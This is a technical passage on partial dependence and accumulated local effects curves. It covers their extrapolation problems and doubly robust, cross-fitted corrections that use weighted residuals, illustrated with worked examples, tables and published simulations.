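Grömping's main objection to ALE is that it attributes part of an interaction to the main effect when the interacting features are correlated. In her linear process, the partial dependence slope for $X_2$ is always 0.5. Up to a constant, the ALE curve is $2.3x_2 - 0.018x_2^2$ at a correlation of $-0.9$ and $-1.3x_2 + 0.018x_2^2$ at 0.9. The squared term is half the squared term in the conditional mean curve. She therefore considers ALE defective whenever both correlation and interaction matter.

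According to Grömping, Apley and Zhu reply that one shouldn't expect an interaction with a correlated feature to stay out of the main effect. She answers that the same excuse would justify the conditional mean curve. Her objection is decisive against reading ALE as an estimate of partial dependence, but it has less force if the goal is to measure local effects, since the effect of a small change in $X_2$ does differ between cases with low and high values. Her own forests also give some support to ALE. Where partial dependence was almost flat because of extrapolation, the ALE curve rose through the middle of the data at roughly the true rate.

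ALE curves are also hard to interpret over long distances, because they add up local effects from different cases at each step. In the running example, the true ALE curve rises by 3.8 between $X_1 = 0$ and $X_1 = 2$, but moving a case typical of either end from 0 to 2 has a different effect. The rise is 2 for a case with $X_2 = 0$, which is typical at $X_1 = 0$, and 5.6 for a case with $X_2 = 1.8$, which is typical at $X_1 = 2$. Molnar and colleagues conclude that ALE is interpretable only locally, within intervals, so a reader should rely on the slope at a point and not on the difference in height between distant points.

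Accumulated local effects (ALE) can also extrapolate. Borgonovo and colleagues note that its evaluation points lie near real rows, yet they list it among the methods exposed to extrapolation. Both statements are correct, because moving one feature across a single interval can leave the data when the features are strongly dependent. At a correlation of 0.9, for example, the last of ten intervals is 1.7 wide, about four times the standard deviation of $X_1$ among cases with the same $X_2$. When the two features are identical, the models $a\,x_1 + (1-a)\,x_2$ all make the same predictions on every real case. The ALE and partial dependence curves for $X_1$ both have slope $a$, so the data determine neither. Only the conditional average of the predictions is the same for all of these models.

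ALE also needs an order for the categories of a categorical feature, since it adds up changes from one category to the next. Apley and Zhu propose a way to choose the order, but the curve depends on which order is used. The subgroup method doesn't need one.

On real data, the advantage of ALE over partial dependence may be small. Selbæk and Hammer found that, across their 13 real data sets, the summed ALE curves explained 71.3% of the variance in the models' predictions and the summed partial dependence curves explained 70.2%, a difference well within chance. They suggest that avoiding extrapolation helps ALE and interactions hurt it, though they didn't test this. When they used the same sums to predict the actual outcomes in the classification data sets, partial dependence did slightly better. The gap is large in the running example, where the true function's ALE curves explain 99.3% of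 its variance and its partial dependence curves explain 65%. In that example, two features are very strongly correlated and also interact, a combination that the average data set probably lacks.

#### Using ALE to locate the problem

Comparing the ALE and partial dependence curves of two models with similar accuracy is a more useful test for bad extrapolation than comparing the two curves of a single model, because those differ even for the true function. In the running example, the true function and the additive model with squared terms predict almost equally well. Between 0 and 2, the partial dependence curve rises by 2.0 for the true function and 4.0 for the additive model, while the ALE curves rise by 3.8 and 4.0. The two models' predictions change by similar amounts for small changes near the data and differ only for rows that hardly ever occur.

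Grömping found the same pattern in data on cars. A random forest explained 87.9% of the variance in fuel economy, and a linear model with interactions explained 87.6%. For horsepower, the linear model's partial dependence curve differed from its own ALE curve and from the forest's partial dependence and ALE curves. She writes that this is probably because the linear model's interactions contribute a lot at extreme combinations, such as high horsepower with a small engine, where the forest's predictions are flat.

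## Correcting the curve for the model's bias

Most ways of avoiding implausible rows estimate something other than partial dependence. An analyst who wants the true partial dependence curve can instead use the fitted model's residuals (recorded outcomes minus predictions) to correct its errors.

### Averaging removes variance but not bias

Statisticians call the Monte Carlo average a plug-in estimate because it uses a fitted model in place of the unknown $f$. Averaging cancels part of the learner's variance, but the learner's average bias remains in full, however many rows the analyst uses.

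Economists and statisticians were studying this average years before Friedman introduced the partial dependence plot. Newey (1994), in *Kernel Estimation of Partial Means and a General Variance Estimator*, called averages of a regression function over some features, with the others held fixed, "partial means". Linton and Nielsen (1995), in *A kernel method of estimating structured nonparametric regression based on marginal integration*, used the same kind of average to estimate the components of additive and multiplicative models. In research on treatments, the dose-response curve gives the mean outcome if everyone received a given dose. It equals the true partial dependence curve when the complementary features satisfy the back-door criterion and every dose is possible for everyone.

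Newey's estimator starts from kernel regression, which predicts the outcome at a point from the cases in a small window around it. With ten independent, evenly spread features and a window covering a tenth of each one's range, only one case in ten billion falls in the window around a given point, but one in ten is that close on the feature of interest alone. Newey proved that when the predictions are averaged over the other features, the standard error of the average shrinks at the same rate as in a regression on the feature of interest alone, however many other features there are.

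The theorem requires the regression function to be smooth and the density of the features to stay above some positive number wherever the average uses them. It also requires a window narrower than the one that predicts best, a choice known as undersmoothing. A narrow window makes each prediction noisy but nearly unbiased, and averaging then removes most of the noise.

For additive models, Horowitz and Mammen (2004), in *Nonparametric Estimation of an Additive Model with a Link Function*, report that Linton and Nielsen and later authors gave conditions under which the error shrinks like $n^{-2/5}$, the best possible rate for a single curve with two continuous derivatives. At this rate, 32 times as many rows cut the error to a quarter. But the conditions require more smoothness as the number of features grows, because the analyst first fits a regression on all the features, and its bias would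 otherwise shrink too slowly. Even the weakest conditions known at the time required more than two derivatives when there were five or more features.

Tuning a model for prediction error works against undersmoothing, because it accepts bias to avoid variance that averaging would have largely removed anyway.

### Four steps to a corrected curve

Kennedy, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *Non-parametric methods for doubly robust estimation of continuous treatment effects*, keep the flexible model and add a correction. In the notation of partial dependence, their method works as follows:

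1. Fit the outcome model $\hat f$ to all the features, as usual.
2. Fit a model $\hat\pi(x_S \mid x_C)$ of the conditional density of the feature of interest, which describes how common each of its values is among cases with given complementary features.
3. Compute a corrected outcome for every row, from its weighted residual and the plug-in average at its own value of the feature.
4. Smooth the corrected outcomes against the feature of interest. The smoothed line is the estimated curve.

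The corrected outcome for row $i$ is

$$\xi_i = \hat w_i\,\big(y_i - \hat f(x^{(i)})\big) + \widehat{\mathrm{PD}}_{\hat f}\big(x_S^{(i)}\big), \qquad \hat w_i = \frac{\frac1n\sum_{j}\hat\pi\big(x_S^{(i)} \mid x_C^{(j)}\big)}{\hat\pi\big(x_S^{(i)} \mid x_C^{(i)}\big)} .$$

The weight $\hat w_i$ compares how common the row's feature value is in the whole population with how common it is among rows with similar values of the other features. A row with an unusual combination of features gets a weight above 1 because the partial dependence average includes more rows like it than the data do.

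Kennedy and colleagues smooth the corrected outcomes by fitting a straight line to them near each value of the feature, giving nearer rows more influence, and taking the line's height at that value. They choose the width of the neighbourhood by cross-validation.

#### Correcting the shrunken predictions

We can do the calculation by hand in a simplified version of the running example. The formula is still $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2^2/2 + x_1x_2$, but $X_2$ is now 1 or $-1$ with equal probability, and $X_1$ is 0 or 2. Suppose $X_1 = 2$ for 80% of the cases with $X_2 = 1$ and for 20% of those with $X_2 = -1$. The true partial dependence at $x_1 = 2$ is the mean of 4.5 and 0.5, which is 2.5, as in the original example.

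The learner again predicts $0.8f$. The table describes ten typical rows with $X_1 = 2$, without the noise. Half of all cases have $X_1 = 2$, so the weights are $0.5/0.8$ and $0.5/0.2$.

| $X_2$ | Rows | Outcome | Prediction | Residual | Weight | Weighted residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 0.625 | 0.5625 |
| $-1$ | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

The plug-in average is $(3.6 + 0.4)/2 = 2.0$. The weighted residuals average $(8 \times 0.5625 + 2 \times 0.25)/10 = 0.5$, and adding this to the plug-in average gives the correct value, 2.5. Without the weights, the residuals would average 0.74 and the corrected value would be 2.74, because most rows with $X_1 = 2$ have $X_2 = 1$, where the model's error is larger. Smoothing is unnecessary because many rows share the value $X_1 = 2$.

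### Why one good model is enough

Let $w = p(x_S)/p(x_S \mid x_C)$ be the true weight. By Bayes' rule, $w\,p(x_C \mid x_S) = p(x_C)$, so among rows with the value $x_S$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,(Y - \hat f)\mid X_S = x_S\big] = \int \big(f - \hat f\big)\,p(x_C)\,dx_C = \mathrm{PD}_f(x_S) - \mathrm{PD}_{\hat f}(x_S).$$

The weighted residuals average to exactly the gap between the true curve and the model's curve. If the analyst uses estimated weights $\hat w$ instead, the expected value of the corrected outcome misses the true curve by

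$$\int \Big(\frac{\hat w}{w} - 1\Big)\big(f - \hat f\big)\,p(x_C)\,dx_C .$$

The remaining bias is zero if either the weights or the outcome model is right, even if the other is wrong. Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust. If both are slightly wrong, the bias is at most the typical relative error of the weights times the typical error of the predictions, so it is much smaller than either error.

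The next table gives the error at $x_1 = 2$ in the simplified example. Each row uses different estimates of the probability that $X_1 = 2$ when $X_2$ is 1 and when it is $-1$.

| Estimated probabilities | Shrinkage of 20% | Shrinkage of 10% | No shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | $-0.50$ | $-0.25$ | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

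Correcting the curve with a bad density model can make it less accurate than leaving it uncorrected. If the density model reverses the probabilities, giving 0.2 and 0.8, the corrected curve for the 20% shrinkage is 1.3 too high.

Kennedy and colleagues show that the error of their curve is the usual smoothing error, which shrinks like $n^{-2/5}$ with the best window, plus the product of the two models' errors. If the outcome model's error shrinks only like $n^{-1/10}$ and the density model's like $n^{-2/5}$, the product shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ and soon becomes negligible, so halving the curve's error takes about six times as many rows. An uncorrected plug-in curve generally inherits the outcome model's rate, so halving its error would take about a thousand times as many. Kennedy and colleagues warn, however, that with several continuous features, fully flexible estimates of both models usually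 converge too slowly for the product to become negligible, so some assumption about the form of at least one model is still necessary.

Their simulation shows the correction's benefits and drawbacks. It used 500 data sets of 10,000 rows each, with a yes-or-no outcome, a treatment ranging from 0 to 20, and four other features that affected both. The table gives the average size of the bias along the curve in percentage points, with the root mean squared error in brackets.

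| Correctly specified model | Plug-in curve | Doubly robust curve |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.65 (2.70) | 1.81 (2.35) |
| Density only | 2.65 (2.70) | 0.26 (0.86) |
| Outcome only | 0.02 (0.47) | 0.20 (1.21) |
| Both | 0.02 (0.47) | 0.25 (0.78) |

When the outcome model was correct, the correction made the curve less accurate because the weighted residuals add noise. With only 100 rows and a correct density model, the correction cut the bias from 2.67 to 1.01 but raised the root mean squared error from 5.54 to 6.28.

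### What sample splitting adds

The correction needs residuals that reflect the model's error on new data, and residuals on the training rows are usually too small. For the memorising learner from the section on choosing data, they are all zero, so the correction would leave its curve unchanged. A model that overfits enough to halve its residuals would get about half the correction it needs.

Cross-fitting solves this problem. The analyst splits the data into folds, as in cross-validation. For each fold, the analyst fits both models on the other folds and computes corrected outcomes for the held-out fold. The analyst then smooths the corrected outcomes from all the folds together.

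Cross-fitting also simplifies the theory. Kennedy and colleagues had to limit how complex the two fitted models could be, and noted that sample splitting would relax the limit. Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Doubly Robust Inference on Causal Derivative Effects for Continuous Treatments*, remove this limit by fitting the models to separate data or cross-fitting them. The general method of combining a doubly robust formula with cross-fitting is called double or debiased machine learning, after *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016). *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) explains it with worked examples and code.

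### Where the weights explode

The derivation divides by $p(x_S \mid x_C)$, so it needs the overlap condition, also known as positivity, from the causal reading of the curve. The theory requires a strict version, in which the density stays above some fixed positive number. The running example fails this condition badly. The table gives the weights for rows with $X_1 = 2$ when the correlation is 0.9.

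| $X_2$ | Weight | Share of cases with $X_1 = 2$ that have this $X_2$ or a lower one |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.09 | 50% |
| 0.93 | 2.1 | 2.3% |
| 0.49 | 35 | 0.13% |
| 0 | 2,200 | 0.002% |
| $-1$ | 240 million | less than one in a billion |

The correction needs rows with low $X_2$, but in a sample of 10,000 rows, those with $X_1$ near 2 typically all have $X_2$ between 0.49 and 3.11. For the learner that shrinks by 20%, these rows supply on average only 0.31 of the missing 0.5, so the corrected curve reaches 2.3 instead of 2.5. Zhang and Chen offer a version that divides by the sum of the weights to make the estimate more stable, but in this example it would overshoot and give about 3.0.

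If a row with $X_2 = 0$ does turn up, its weight multiplies its noise by 2,200 in the sum. Among cases with a given $X_1$, the variance of the weights is infinite once the correlation exceeds about 0.71. Noise then makes the correction unreliable even if the outcome model is perfect, and the usual standard error is of little use. At a correlation of 0.5 the variance of the weights is finite, but at $x_1 = 2$ weighting still makes the variance that noise adds to an average of residuals 7.8 times as large.

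The weights also depend on the far tail of the density model, where there is almost no data to fit it. If the estimated standard deviation of $X_1$ given $X_2$ is 0.5 instead of 0.44, the weight at $X_2 = 0$ falls from 2,200 to about 220.

Capping the weights at 10 stabilises the estimate, but it again recovers only about 0.3 of the missing 0.5, because the cap removes the rows that could have corrected the extrapolation. The method therefore works best where overlap is good, and there it can remove ordinary biases such as shrinkage. It cannot estimate what happens at combinations that the data lack. *A Practical Guide to Estimating Conditional Marginal Effects* (Liu, Liu and Xu, 2025), which targets the conditional curve, also requires strict overlap to rule out extreme weights. Plotting the weights against the feature of interest is a useful check before trusting any corrected curve.

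Zhang and Chen prove that more data doesn't help when some combinations are impossible. Even if the true function is additive, the standard weighted estimate of the curve's slope converges to the true slope times the share of the population for whom the value is possible. That share is about a fifth at $x_1 = 2$ in the earlier variant of the running process, where 79% of the averaged rows are impossible.

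Their remedy is to assume that the feature of interest doesn't interact with the others. The curve's slope at $x_S$ is then the average slope among real cases near $x_S$, which can be estimated from the data, and adding up these slopes gives the curve. This is the formula for accumulated local effects with a different constant. If the assumption is wrong, the result is not partial dependence. In the running example, which has an interaction, the formula gives 4.75 at $x_1 = 2$, where the partial dependence is 2.5.

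### Estimating an average slope instead

A single number that summarizes the whole population is much easier to estimate than a curve. *A Simple and General Debiased Machine Learning Theorem with Finite Sample Guarantees* (Chernozhukov, Newey and Singh, 2021) shows that the errors of debiased estimates shrink like $n^{-1/2}$ for such summaries, and more slowly for local quantities such as the height of a curve at one point. The slope at one point is harder still to estimate. The error in Zhang and Chen's estimate shrinks at best like $n^{-2/7}$, so halving it takes about eleven times as many rows.

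Klyne and Shah (2023), in *Average Partial Effect Estimation Using Double Machine Learning*, estimate the average partial effect, which is the mean of $\partial f/\partial x_S$ over real cases. In general, this is the average slope of the accumulated local effects curve. Klyne and Shah describe it as the average slope of the partial dependence plot, which is right if the feature is independent of the others or doesn't interact with them, but not in general. For $f = x_1^2x_2$ with a correlation of 0.9 between the features, the partial dependence curve for $X_1$ is flat, while the average partial effect is 1.8. In the running example, both curves have an average slope of 1.

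The correction replaces the density weight with the score, $\rho = \partial \log p(x_S \mid x_C)/\partial x_S$, which measures how quickly the density changes. Integration by parts shows that the mean slope of any well-behaved function $g$ equals the mean of $-\rho g$. Applying this to the model's error, $f - \hat f$, gives the estimate

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\frac{\partial \hat f}{\partial x_S}\big(x^{(i)}\big) - \hat\rho\big(x^{(i)}\big)\big(y_i - \hat f(x^{(i)})\big)\Big].$$

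At $X_1 = 2$ and $X_2 = 0$, the score is about $-10.5$, which is a far smaller multiplier in magnitude than 2,200. With 500 rows, noise of variance 1 and accurate fitted models, the estimated average slope has a standard error of 0.11, even though the correlation is 0.9.

A model can predict well and still have very poor slopes, and a tree's slopes are useless. Klyne and Shah therefore smooth the fitted model's predictions along the feature of interest, which gives even a forest a usable slope. The score is also difficult to estimate in many dimensions, so they assume that the feature equals a mean plus a standard deviation times an independent error, where the mean and standard deviation depend on the other features. Any learner can estimate these two functions, which leaves only a one-dimensional score to estimate. Their R package, drape, implements the method.

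An assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Klyne and Shah point out that when the complementary features are continuous, a test for a non-zero average slope that is valid for every distribution cannot detect an effect more often than it raises a false alarm.

### Partial dependence of a treatment effect

The same correction applies when the vertical axis shows the effect of a treatment. In *Flexibly Estimating and Interpreting Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Laparoscopic Surgery*, Bonvini, Zeng and colleagues (2023) compared keyhole with open surgery in 116,234 patients with an inflamed gallbladder. They wanted to know how the benefit varies with age and with a score for the patient's remaining risk. A curve of average benefit by age could partly reflect risk, so they also estimated the partial dependence of the effect.

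The corrected outcome uses models of the outcome under each type of surgery, the chance of having keyhole surgery, and the density of the feature of interest given the other effect modifiers. The curve is consistent if the outcome models are right, or if the other two are both right. Keyhole surgery reduced the risk of a complication or a long hospital stay by 6 to 7 percentage points on average, with the largest benefit between the ages of 60 and 70. The partial dependence and conditional curves for age were very similar. For the risk score, the effect varied less in the partial dependence curve than in the conditional curve.

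Bonvini and colleagues also simulated two correlated features with a known effect. With 1,000 rows, the error of the corrected partial dependence curve grew as the correlation rose, and an additive model fitted to the corrected effects was more accurate. The true effect was additive, which favours the additive model.

### What the correction costs

The Monte Carlo average can include rows without outcomes, but computing the residuals requires outcomes. The method also needs a density model, and cross-fitting with five folds means fitting both it and the outcome model five times. Step 3 requires the plug-in average at each row's own feature value, which takes 100 million predictions for 10,000 rows. Computing the average on a grid and interpolating avoids most of these predictions.

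Smoothing brings back a small bias wherever the true curve bends, so a standard confidence band is centred on a smoothed version of the true curve. Bonvini and colleagues tried subtracting an estimate of this bias, but this raised the overall error in their simulations.

The corrected curve also no longer describes the fitted model, because it depends on the recorded outcomes as well as on the predictions. In the running example, the linear regression has a partial dependence of 3.4 at $x_1 = 2$, and with good overlap and accurate weights, the correction would move this to the true value. Someone auditing the regression therefore needs the uncorrected curve.
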